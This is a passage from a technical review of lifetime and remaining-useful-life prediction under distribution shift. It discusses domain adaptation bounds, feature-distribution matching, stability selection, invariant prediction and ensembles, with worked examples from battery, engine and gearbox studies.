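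The paper also tests this directly by refitting Severson and colleagues' elastic net to random subsets of the battery cells. The error fell from about 19% with 20 cells to 12% with 60 and 9.8% with 100, roughly in proportion to n^(−0.41), where n is the number of cells. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.28 to 0.54, which includes the value of about 0.5 that percentage error should follow if squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. The paper instead compares the result with an exponent of 1, and finds agreement only after subtracting an estimated floor of 8% from every error.

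### Is fleet variance irreducible?

The paper attributes part of every predictor's error to fleet variance, which comes from differences between units of the same type. It says that neither more data nor a more complex model will help if this part exceeds the target accuracy. The fleet variance is roughly σ²/3, where σ is the standard deviation of unit lifespans.

The factor of 1/3 comes from comparing units at the same fraction of their lives. When a fraction τ of its life is over, a unit that lasts T − T̄ cycles longer than average has (T − T̄)(1 − τ) more cycles left than the average unit at the same fraction, and the average of (1 − τ)² over a whole life is 1/3. But a predictor is given how long a unit has run, not what fraction of its life is over. Among units that have run for the same time, the variance in cycles left is σ², as for the plain clock described earlier.

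Both versions are reducible for a model that can infer a unit's own rate of wear. Suppose damage rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at failure, and a sensor measures it without noise. If the reading is x after t cycles, the unit has exactly t(1 − x)/x cycles left, however much lifespans vary. For example, a unit with a reading of 0.25 after 500 cycles has 1,500 left.

With a noisy sensor, the floor is the variance in lifespan that remains once the signal is known. If the signal accounts for 86% of the total variance in lifespan, σ², the floor is 14% of σ².

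The battery data confirm this. Severson and colleagues' cells have a σ of about 370 cycles, so σ/√3 is about 214. All three of their models had an RMSE below that on the primary test set, between 91 and 138 cycles. The paper acknowledges this exception and explains that the models' features describe individual cells.

For FD001, its first estimate of the floor is 27.7 cycles, compared with about 10 in published results. The paper then reduces the relative spread of lifespans from 25% to 10%, to allow for differences in initial health that a model can detect, and gets 11.1 cycles. But differences that a model can detect do not contribute to irreducible error.

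A model that uses only the average lifespan cannot have a mean squared error below the fleet variance. A model with a good feature can, but only as long as the feature's relation to lifespan holds.

### How little early data can contain

A feature may also fail because the model receives it too early in a unit's life. Suppose damage grows as (t/T)^β and the unit fails when damage reaches 1. With β = 3, which the paper uses for bearings, damage halfway through the unit's life is only one-eighth of the failure level.

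The paper measures the information in a signal by the squared rate at which damage grows, relative to the noise. That rate is proportional to (t/T)^(β − 1). Integrating its square over the first fraction c of life gives a fraction c^(2β − 1) of the total information about the current level of damage.

Predicting the failure time is harder. A small change in T alters the damage curve by an amount proportional to t/T times its slope, so early readings count for less. Their share is c^(2β + 1):

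| Damage law | Life observed | Information about current damage | Information about failure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (β = 1) | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Linear (β = 1) | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Cubic (β = 3) | 50% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Cubic (β = 3) | 80% | 33% | 21% |

The last column is correct if each reading has its own independent error. In the paper's stated noise model, disturbances instead accumulate like a random walk, and the share for failure time halfway through a cubic life is also 3.1%. Uncertainty about the failure time is then about 6 times as large halfway through life as at the end, compared with 11 times if the errors are independent.

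These shares depend on the assumed curve. For batteries, the paper assumes that damage grows fastest at the start, which implies that the first 12% of life contains 88% of the information about current damage. In a planning example, it counts 200 cells removed halfway through their lives as equivalent to 198 complete runs, although their full lifetimes would be unknown. The paper does warn that early data may provide little information about how the curve bends later.

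The assumed curve also fits Severson and colleagues' cells poorly, because most of them had lost no capacity by cycle 100. ΔQ variance still predicted their lifetimes well, so measuring a different signal can help more than recording the same one for longer.

### A bound for a different population

All these results assume that new units come from the training population. The standard bound for a different population comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two classes, such as short-lived and long-lived cells, and the error is the probability of choosing the wrong class. For every classifier in a given class,

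target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

- The source error is the classifier's error in the population that supplied the training data.
- The divergence d compares the feature values of the two populations. Take two classifiers from the class and measure how often they disagree in each population. ½d is the largest gap between these two frequencies for any pair.
- λ is the smallest total of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

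The proof compares a classifier h with the best joint classifier h*, whose combined error on the two populations is λ. In the target population, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the source population, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Researchers can estimate d without knowing any target outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related divergence can be calculated from how well a classifier distinguishes source examples from target examples. λ includes target error, so quantifying it usually requires at least some labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes.

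A change in the relation between feature and outcome affects the bound through λ. Suppose a feature is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2 in both populations. Source cells are short-lived if the feature is above 0, and target cells if it is above 1. A classifier with a threshold of 0 is perfect in the source population and wrong for a quarter of target cells. Here d is 0 because the feature has the same distribution in both populations, and λ is 0.25 because no threshold has a lower total error across the two populations. The bound equals the classifier's actual target error, but an engineer without target labels would see only a classifier that is perfect on source cells and two identical feature distributions.

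Giving the model more inputs can lower λ but raise d. Suppose the model also receives the charging protocol, and the source and target populations use different protocols. One classifier could then use a threshold of 0 for one protocol and 1 for the other, so λ would be 0. But two classifiers of this kind could agree on every source cell and disagree on every target cell. This raises ½d to 1, so the bound no longer rules out any target error rate.

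### When making populations look alike does harm

Engineers can measure d but not λ, so many adaptation algorithms train a network to produce features with the same distribution in both populations. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching the distributions makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

In their example, source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is right for both. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both populations evenly between 0 and 1, but class 1 is then the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any prediction a classifier makes for a given value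 is now right in one population and wrong in the other, so the classifier's two error rates add up to 1.

Alignment reduced ½d from 1 to 0 and raised λ from 0 to 1. This moved the penalty from ½d, which engineers can measure, to λ, which they cannot.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a general limit for cases where the mix of outcomes differs. If the features have identical distributions in the two populations, then

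source error + target error ≥ ½J,

where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two mixes of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no outcome in common. If half of the source cells and a tenth of the target cells are short-lived, J is 0.147, so the two errors add up to at least 7.3%.

A simpler argument gives a much higher lower bound on the error in this example. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, a classifier must label the same share q of cells as short-lived in each. Its error is at least |q − 0.5| in one population and |q − 0.1| in the other, and these add up to at least 0.4. A classifier that is perfect on the source cells must therefore mislabel at least 40% of the target cells.

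The same reasoning applies to predicted lifetimes. If alignment forces the average prediction to be the same in both populations, but the true averages differ by 300 cycles, the two mean absolute errors add up to at least 300 cycles. The median lives of Severson and colleagues' two test sets differ by more than 300 cycles.

Zhao and colleagues tested feature alignment on three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. In four transfers between collections, accuracy on the target images rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source images kept rising. This fits the theory, but the later decline could also have other causes. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features and minimise source error are fundamentally flawed when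 the outcome mixes differ.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that alignment can also remove information from a learned representation that a model needs to predict target outcomes, while keeping what it needs to predict source outcomes. Nobody can observe the resulting error without target labels. The paper also gives examples in which ordinary training on source data alone works better than alignment.

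### Newer bounds

Ben-David and colleagues' bound covers only classification. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, proved one that also covers regression. For absolute error it reads

target MAE ≤ source MAE + LC + K.

C is the average distance between the feature values of paired source and target units, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. (A small extra term makes the pairing unique.) L is the steepest slope of the model. K is the average difference between the outcome distributions of the paired units, so it is defined even if the two populations have no feature values in common. An older version of the bound compares the two populations' relations between feature and outcome at the same feature value, which is impossible if only one population contains that value.

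K can be large even when the relation has not changed. If both populations in the worked example with two lines follow the training line, with slope −1, but the feature's mean rises from 0 to 2, then C is 2. The outcomes of paired units also differ by 2 on average, so K is 2 as well. The bound is 0.25 + 2 + 2 = 4.25, while the actual error stays at 0.25.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on the task of predicting the temperature at which a mutated enzyme loses its structure. They trained a network on the 60 enzyme families with the smallest training errors and applied it to 120 others. The bound was generally just above the observed error, and K contributed a large part of it. They attribute the failures to relations that change from one family to another. This may be right, but K would also be large if the families differed mainly in their features. Estimating K requires outcomes from the target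 families, and with enough of those, one can measure the model's error directly.

A bound can also ignore differences that are irrelevant to the prediction. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine photographs of cats and dogs whose top-left pixel is red in every training image and yellow in a new one. Two classifiers could agree on every red-pixel image and disagree on every yellow-pixel image, so d can be at its maximum even though nobody would expect the pixel to matter.

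One guarantee covers classifiers that use at most k features. It requires that the true rule be the same in the training and held-out populations, and that the features that the true rule or the learned classifier uses have the same joint distribution in both. All other features may change in any way. The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of available features.

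This supports using few features, as the Voltaiq comparison did, but it doesn't protect a model whose chosen feature changes. When no classifier is right in both populations, Aaronson and colleagues need an extra term in their bound, which is again λ.

Another approach is to sample many populations, treating each as one random draw, much as the lifetime bound treats each run. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) take this approach in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They assume that one classifier does reasonably well in all of the populations, for example with an error of at most 30%. Their method picks the classifier whose worst error across the sampled populations is lowest. If the class of classifiers is simple enough to learn from a single population, a finite number of sampled populations is enough to find a classifier that does reasonably well in nearly all the others.

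That number can still be large compared with the available datasets. If a finished model succeeds on 12 new datasets drawn at random, this shows with 95% confidence only that it would fail on at most 22% of such datasets, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. This calculation also doesn't cover a new battery chemistry, which is not a random draw from past ones. For an arbitrary new population, the bound in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) includes the distance between that population and a mixture of the training ones. Engineers cannot calculate this distance before they have data from the new population.

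### Two futures with the same training data

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions a guarantee needs when no target labels are available. They considered three: the feature values have similar distributions, some classifier in the class does well in both populations, and the relation between features and outcomes is the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two is missing, the other two assumptions are not enough for a guarantee. Covariate shift alone is a weak assumption. If the two populations share no feature values, the source data may contain no information about the relation at the target's feature values.

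They also examined a common remedy, which gives more weight to training units whose feature values are common in the target population. They found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet this reweighting greatly improves predictions in one and badly damages them in the other.

A guarantee about new units requires some assumption linking their population to the training population. Suppose the new units follow y = x in one case and y = −x in another, with the same training data and new feature values in both. A model then makes the same prediction ŷ in both cases, with squared errors of (ŷ − x)² and (ŷ + x)². Their sum is 2ŷ² + 2x², which is at least 2x². If x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected squared error is therefore at least 1 in one of the cases, which is no better than always predicting the mean.

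More training units cannot lower this limit, because they are the same in both worlds. Without an assumption linking the populations, no bound can guarantee that a model will beat a constant guess on new units, however well it predicts the training units. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar pair of worlds for systems that can switch from a calm state to a crisis. If the training data contain only calm periods, the unavoidable extra error grows with the probability of a crisis and with how much the two states differ.

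A guarantee for real-valued outcomes must also assume a limit on how extreme the new outcomes can be. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that without this limit, the new population might contain an extremely rare unit with an enormous outcome that cannot be predicted from the training data. The cap B sets the limit for remaining life, but knowing B does not let us distinguish a world where y = x from one where y = −x. A single labelled unit from the new population would, as long as its feature value is not zero.

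## Choosing stable features and combining models

Engineers who have no data from the new population can still check whether a feature's success depends on chance results in a few units, or compare several training populations. They can also average models that make different mistakes.

### Stability selection

A feature that wins a search by luck usually owes its win to particular units, so it should often lose when some of those units are missing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a method that works with almost any procedure for choosing features. Applied to lifetime data, it has five steps:

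1. Draw half of the units at random, keeping all windows of a unit together.
2. Run the selection procedure on that half and let it pick q of the p candidate features.
3. Repeat the first two steps about 100 times, with a new random half each time.
4. For each feature, calculate the share of halves in which the procedure picked it.
5. Keep the features whose share is at least a threshold π, such as 0.9.

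Let V be the number of noise features (those with no relation to the outcome once the relevant features are in the model) that survive. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, under certain assumptions, its expected value is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

If the procedure picks 5 of 100 candidates and the threshold is 0.9, the bound is 25/(0.8 × 100), or about 0.31. A single run on data with no relevant features would always pick 5 noise features.

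The bound is easiest to derive if we draw the halves in pairs, with each pair splitting all the units in two. A feature that the procedure picks in 90% of all halves must be picked in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs, or a fraction 2π − 1 in general. A noise feature has a chance of at most q/p of being picked in one half. The two halves share no units, so its chance of being picked in both is at most (q/p)², which is 0.0025 here. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it is picked in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs is at most 0.0025/0.8, or 0.0031. With 100 features, the expected number of noise features selected is therefore at most 0.31.

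This argument needs three assumptions. The units must be independent draws from one population. The procedure must pick relevant features at least as well as random guessing. All noise features must be interchangeable, so that the procedure does not favor some over others. The third assumption is doubtful for battery features because many of them partly reflect the charging protocol.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the second and third assumptions by using the paired halves directly. Their bound covers features that the procedure rarely picks, whether or not they are noise, so it does not limit noise features that the procedure picks often. For example, suppose the procedure picks 50 of 1,000 features per half and the threshold is 0.6. Among features with a below-average chance of selection (under 5%), the expected number that survive is then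 at most a quarter of the expected number that a single run picks.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the original method on 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features and vitamin production as the outcome. They shuffled the values of all but six genes among the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and the outcome. The lasso, a relative of the elastic net, picked 14 shuffled genes when cross-validation set its penalty. With stability selection, the first four genes to emerge were all unshuffled ones. When they also varied the penalty at random from gene to gene, all six came ahead of every shuffled gene. (They had drawn the six from the 200 genes most strongly associated with the outcome.)

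The resampling must use whole units. If an engineer resamples windows instead, every half contains windows from every unit, so a feature that matches the six units' lifetimes by luck will be selected in nearly every half.

Even with whole units, the method needs a reasonable number of them. With six units, each half has only three, and in any three units about five of 100 noise features will have a correlation with lifetime of at least 0.997. A good feature would rarely make the top five in 90% of the halves, so the method would usually return nothing. With 40 units, each half has 20, the corresponding correlation is only 0.44, and a good feature would almost always pass.

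According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), the number of picks, q, should be large enough for all relevant features to be chosen, but the bound on false selections grows with the square of q. With 100 candidates and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about one when q is nine. Two almost identical features can both miss the threshold, because if the procedure picks between them at random, each is selected in only about half of the runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often at least one feature from a related set is selected to avoid this.

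All the halves come from the same population, so a stable feature can still fail in another population. In the earlier example with two features, x₂ measured the outcome more precisely than x₁ until its sign reversed in a new population. A procedure that picks one feature would choose x₂ in almost every half of a large training set, so stability selection would rate x₂ as highly stable. The percentile range that failed on Severson and colleagues' later batch might also have been rated stable, since almost all the training cells had the shoulder it depended on.

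### Invariant causal prediction

Testing for stability across populations requires data from more than one. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of direct causes. If a model includes every direct cause of an outcome, the relation between those causes and the outcome stays the same when other conditions change, as long as nothing alters the outcome by another route. Their method uses this property as a test:

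1. Take every possible subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a regression and test whether the same coefficients and the same error variance hold in every population. A faster version fits one regression to all the data and compares the errors' mean and variance between populations.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Return only the features that appear in every remaining subset.

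If the tests have a 5% error rate, the returned features are all direct causes with at least 95% probability. This is because the true set of causes is one of the subsets, so the method can return a wrong feature only if the test wrongly rejects that set.

One of their examples uses experiments that disabled genes. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in ordinary samples, so the empty subset failed. After they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only the second gene passed.

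The guarantee doesn't cover how many causes the method will find. With a single population, every test passes, including the one for the empty subset, so the method returns nothing. It also tends to return nothing when there are few units, because the tests then have little power to reject any subset. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since 20 features have about a million subsets and 100 have about 10³⁰.

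A more basic difficulty in lifetime prediction is that most useful features don't themselves affect lifetime. ΔQ variance, for example, predicts lifetime because damage both shortens a battery's life and changes its discharge curve. Suppose that x₁ = y + e₁, as in the two-feature example, and that y has mean 0 in one population and 1 in another. The best prediction from x₁ is x₁/2 in the first population and x₁/2 + 1/2 in the second, so x₁ fails the test even though it measures y in the same way in both. Operating conditions such as temperature and charging rate are better candidates because they do affect lifetime. But a new cell design can also change lifetime directly, which breaks the method's main assumption unless the features describe the design.

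Engineers with only one dataset can divide it into groups themselves. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the grouping variable is not a consequence of the outcome. Engineers could therefore group cells by production date, but not by lifetime, the outcome itself, because separating short-lived cells from long-lived ones changes the relation between causes and outcome within each group.

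### Invariant risk minimisation and worst-group training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It trains a network to compute features for which the same final weights are best in every training population, rather than testing subsets of given features. Suppose the sign of x₂ is reversed for 5% of units in one population and 20% in another. The best weight for x₂ alone is 0.72 in the first and 0.48 in the second, while the best weight for x₁ is 0.5 in both, so a network that met the condition would have to rely on x₁. If the sign were reversed for 5% of units in both populations, the condition would give no reason to prefer x₁.

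Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, allows for differences between populations by giving more weight to the one with the largest error. In the earlier example with two lines, the outcome followed −x in one population and −0.5x in another. Fitting one line to equal numbers of units from each gave expected squared errors of 0.26 and 0.13. The line that minimises the larger error is about ŷ = 0.11 − 0.69x, which has an error of 0.21 in both populations and at most 0.21 in any mixture of them. In a population with a third slope, the error can exceed 0.21.

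### A fair comparison with ordinary training

Published results for such methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and tune them differently. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven collections of images, each divided into several populations, or domains, such as photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain. They tried each of nine training methods with 20 random choices of settings and ran the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

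They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time. The third uses labelled images from the test domain itself, which would not be available in real use. The average accuracies were:

| Training method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving out a domain | Chosen on test domain |
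|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Worst-group training | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Best of the eight alternatives | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The best alternatives in the table, CORAL and MMD, are designed to give the network's features similar distributions in every domain. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. Both had helped develop IRM the year before, so they had no obvious bias against it.

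Averaging hides a large difference on Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted digits. In this set, the relation between colour and label changes between domains, whereas in most of the other collections the style of the images changes but their relation to the labels probably doesn't. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% on Coloured MNIST and ordinary training reached 58.5%. When they chose settings on the training domains, all nine methods scored about 52%.

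IRM could therefore find a better solution, but validation on the training domains didn't identify the settings that produced it. Colour helps prediction in those domains, so networks that use it score better on validation images from them. Of the seven cases, this one is most like a battery feature whose slope changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

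Their results are from 2020 and cover image classifiers of moderate size, so they do not show how newer methods or larger pretrained networks would compare in 2026. However, the 2025 finding that last-layer retraining works mainly by using better-balanced examples fits the same pattern, because the data mattered more than the special training step.

### What averaging can remove

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them. If each of M models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

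ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

This is the earlier formula for averaging windows from one unit, with models in place of windows. Averaging ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 leaves 0.8 + 0.02, or 82%, of the variance of a single model. Averaging a thousand still leaves about 80%. Models trained on the same few units tend to have highly correlated errors because they all learn the peculiarities of those units.

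Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share. Suppose σ² is 1 and every model is unbiased in the training population but has a squared bias of 3 in a new one. The ensemble of ten lowers the expected squared error by 18% in the training population, from 1 to 0.82, but by less than 5% in the new population, from 4 to 3.82.

For the same reason, disagreement between the models is a poor measure of their error. With a correlation of 0.8, the spread of the ten predictions reflects only 20% of the variance, so its standard deviation is about 45% of a single model's. The spread also excludes the bias that the models share.

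Averaging helps more if the models use different features. In the two-feature example, an engineer could fit one model to x₁ and another to x₂, then average their predictions. The expected squared errors compare as follows:

| Model | Training population | x₂ becomes uninformative | x₂ reverses sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x₂ only | 0.20 | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| Both features, fitted together | 0.17 | 1.28 | 2.39 |
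| Average of the two one-feature models | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.43 |

The average predicts slightly worse than the joint model in training and much better after either change, because it gives x₂ a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.67. If x₂ reverses sign, it still does worse than guessing the mean, which has an error of 1. The squared error of an average can never exceed the mean of its members' squared errors, but it can be much higher than that of the best member. Without data from the new population, the engineer can't tell which member is best.

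### Selecting features for a different gearbox

Experiments on lifetimes rarely separate the effect of averaging from the effect of choosing different features. Löwen, Wissbrock and colleagues tried many combinations in *Filter-based feature selection for prognostics incorporating cross correlations and failure thresholds*, presented at a 2024 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society. They ran three electric motors with gearboxes under excessive load until the gearboxes failed. They trained on two gearboxes of one type and tested on a third of a different type, which lasted about 790 hours, roughly four times as long as the shorter-lived training gearbox.

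They computed 20,296 features from currents and voltages recorded once an hour, and divided each feature by its typical value early in the run. The usual approach would rank all these features by how steadily they change over time and keep the top five. Löwen and colleagues added two filters:

1. For each feature, set a failure threshold that both training gearboxes reach by the end of their lives. Discard the feature if either gearbox reaches the threshold before 85% of its life is over. This left 724 features.
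2. If two features have a correlation above 0.98, keep only the higher-ranked one. This left 451.

The first filter addresses a weakness of the health-indicator scores discussed earlier. A plain clock rises steadily in every run, but it would fail this filter if the training gearboxes had clearly different lifespans, because it would reach the threshold too early in the longer-lived gearbox's run.

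They tried six ranking methods with five kinds of model, which gave 30 combinations for each approach. The target was a health value that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a gearbox's life, so always predicting 0.5 has an RMSE of about 0.29. The results on the test gearbox were:

| Result | Ranking only | With the two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RMSE | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Highest RMSE | 0.58 | 0.56 |
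| Combinations with an RMSE of 0.2 or lower | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Combinations with an RMSE of 0.4 or higher | 12 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The shift across all 30 combinations is better evidence for the filters than the improvement from 0.19 to 0.14, because Löwen and colleagues picked the best combination by its error on the test gearbox. An engineer with a new gearbox would have to choose before seeing that error, and could easily pick a combination that does worse than a constant guess. The study also had only one test gearbox, and it helped that this gearbox, like the other two, had a destroyed bearing next to the same gear wheel.

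Random forests, which average many decision trees, did best on the test gearbox. Choosing a model by its error on the training gearboxes would not have selected them, because Gaussian processes had practically no error there, while forests averaged 0.017. The forests' success is only weak evidence for ensembles, because a forest also differs from a linear model in how it treats unfamiliar values. When a feature leaves its training range, a tree's prediction stops changing, while a linear model's prediction keeps rising or falling.

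### Adding a different kind of measurement

In *Early-Cycle Current Pulses Enable ML-Based Battery Cycle Life Predictions Across Manufacturers*, Sours, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested whether features from short current pulses transfer better than those from whole discharge curves. They cycled 57 commercial cells from Samsung, BAK and LG, and each maker's cells had a different combination of electrode materials. The cells ran at up to three temperatures and in up to three voltage ranges, with three cells under each set of conditions. The researchers excluded seven cells that failed early or aged too little.

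Every 100 cycles, Sours and colleagues applied a 10-second pulse at each of ten charge levels. The voltage drop divided by the current gives the cell's internal resistance at that level. Their features were these resistances, statistics of the ΔQ curve, the same statistics for the short stretches of curve around each pulse, and the slope and intercept of early capacity. A stepwise search reduced these roughly 88 features to between 10 and 20. They then converted the remaining features into uncorrelated combinations and fitted an elastic net.

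The table gives mean absolute errors in cycles for three definitions of the end of life, as a percentage of initial capacity:

| Test and features | 90% | 85% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of cells, ΔQ statistics only | 134 | 259 | 359 |
| Random split of cells, pulse features only | 40 | 109 | 202 |
| Random split of cells, all features | 46 | 145 | 163 |
| One maker held out, all features | 105 | 160 | 230 |

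Lifetimes ranged from 700 to 2,400 cycles. When one maker's cells were held out, the pulse features cut the error by more than half for the 85% and 80% definitions. When a combination of temperature and voltage range was held out, they cut the error for the 85% definition from over 400 cycles to just over 100. The models that used only ΔQ statistics predicted lifetimes that were too long for short-lived cells and too short for long-lived ones, as happens when a model does little better than predicting the mean for every cell.

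The improvement has a plausible physical explanation. Several kinds of damage raise a cell's resistance before they reduce its capacity much, and the ten pulses show at which charge levels the resistance has risen. These extra measurements could distinguish ageing processes that ΔQ variance combines into one number. In the earlier comparison, where ΔQ variance transferred better alone than with other features, the added features came from the usual cycling data rather than a new type of test.

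The size of the improvement is less certain. Sours and colleagues had no separate test set, and they tuned the number of features for each kind of split. They used 20 features when holding out a group of three identical cells, 12 when holding out a set of conditions, and 10 when holding out a manufacturer. They describe nested cross-validation for the elastic net's settings but not for the stepwise search, so selection bias may have lowered the errors. For the 85% definition, holding out whole conditions gave a lower error than the random split, although it should be the harder test, which suggests that the error estimates are imprecise.

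The cells came from only three makers, so they represent only three populations. All of them had nickel-rich cathodes and mostly graphite anodes, and the same laboratories tested them on the same schedule. Sours and colleagues point out that the result does not extend to lithium iron phosphate cells.

### Hierarchical models

When units fall into known groups, an engineer can fit one line to all of them or a separate line to each group. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It gives each group its own slope but assumes that the slopes vary around a common one. Suppose the slopes have a variance of τ² around the common slope b, and that group j's own data give an estimate bⱼ with an error variance of vⱼ. The best combined estimate is

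(τ²bⱼ + vⱼb) / (τ² + vⱼ).

If the common slope is −0.75, a group's own estimate is −0.3 and τ² is 0.04, a large group with an error variance of 0.01 gets a combined slope of −0.39, close to its own estimate. A small group with an error variance of 0.16 gets −0.66, much closer to the common slope. If τ² is zero, every group gets the common line, and if τ² is very large, every group gets its own.

*Failure-Mode-Informed Development of Remaining Useful Life Prognostics* (Fathi, Mitici and colleagues, PHM Society, 2026) tested fully separate models on the C-MAPSS subset FD003, whose engines fail in one of two ways but aren't labeled by failure type. A neural network compressed the sensor readings to two numbers, and a clustering method divided the results into two groups. Separate XGBoost models for the groups had an RMSE of 17.62 cycles on the 100 test engines, compared with 18.18 for one model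 trained on all the data.

A 3% gain on 100 engines could easily be chance. But each separate model had only about half of the training data, so the grouping must have made up for the smaller training sets. The grouping was least reliable early on. With 100 to 125 cycles left, the assigned failure type changed at least once for 14 of the 100 test engines, so Fathi and colleagues could not always tell which model to use while an engine was still fairly healthy.

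The hierarchical model that Li and colleagues fitted to their pouch cells, mentioned earlier, shares information between its four stress groups. The stress value is the average of √(charging rate × depth of discharge) and √(discharging rate × depth of discharge). They assigned whole operating conditions to the training or test sets, with these numbers of cells in each group:

| Average stress | Training cells | Deep-discharge test cells | Shallow-discharge test cells |
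|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 41 | 24 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 18 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 0 | 23 |

Each group's line has coefficients that depend on stress, and the model learns this dependence from all four groups together. Each group also has its own noise level.

On the shallow-discharge cells, the hierarchical model had a lower MAPE than ordinary regression on the same two features (21.8% against 24.4%) and a lower RMSE (7.3 weeks against 7.8). Its MAPE on the deep-discharge cells was slightly higher. We would expect this trade-off if ordinary regression mainly fits the heavily stressed cells that make up most of the training set. With depth of discharge as a third feature, the hierarchical model's MAPE on the shallow-discharge cells was 24.1%, against 33.0% for ordinary regression.

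The improvement of 2.6 percentage points is uncertain because it comes from 49 cells under about 14 operating conditions. The hierarchical model also did better than the settings-only model, which had a MAPE of 23.7%, but the hierarchical model's groups gave it some information about the settings.

This model's training data also included cells under stress similar to that of the shallow-discharge cells. Each shallow-discharge cell belonged to a group with at least 12 training cells, and 45 of the 49 were in the two groups under the least stress. The model could therefore predict their lifetimes with lines fitted partly to other gently used cells. For a stress level far outside the training range, it would have to extrapolate a relation between stress and slope learned from only four groups.

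## Adapting a model to a new unit or population

The methods in the previous section used no data from the new population. Engineers often have some, and their options depend on whether the data include any lifetimes:

| Data from the target population | Possible methods |
|---|---|
| None | Choose stable features, average different models, or train on many source populations |
| Feature values, but no failures yet | Give more weight to similar source units, or make the two feature distributions alike |
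| A few complete runs | Correct or refit the model, or fine-tune a pretrained network |

The second row describes a fleet that has recently entered service, so its sensors are recording but no unit has failed yet. Researchers usually test methods for this case on complete target runs with the labels hidden. An engineer with such a run would already have the labels, because counting back from the failure gives the remaining life at every earlier reading.

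### Reweighting the source units

Importance weighting, which assumes pure covariate shift, gives each source unit the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

where p_T and p_S are the densities of the feature values in the target and source populations. The weighted average error over source units then has the same expected value as the average error over target units. Engineers can estimate the weights without estimating either density:

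1. Pool the feature values of n_S source units and n_T target units.
2. Train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that a unit with features x comes from the target population.
3. Give each source unit the weight (n_S/n_T) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
4. Fit the lifetime model to the source units, multiplying each unit's squared error by its weight.

Early methods for adapting regression models used weights of this kind, according to Nejjar, Geissmann and colleagues (2024) in *Domain adaptation via alignment of operation profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime prediction*.

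Weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit the whole relation. Suppose the outcome is exactly x², and x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in the source population and 1 in the target. The variance is 1 in both. The best line for the source units is horizontal, and its expected squared error on target units is 7. With the weights, the best line is ŷ = 2x, which has an error of 2.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size to (Σw)²/Σw². In this example, 100 source units give an effective sample size of about 37. If the target mean were 2 instead of 1, it would be about 2, because a handful of extreme units would carry nearly all the weight. If a straight line already describes the relation, weighting makes the estimates noisier without removing any bias.

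### Matching the feature distributions

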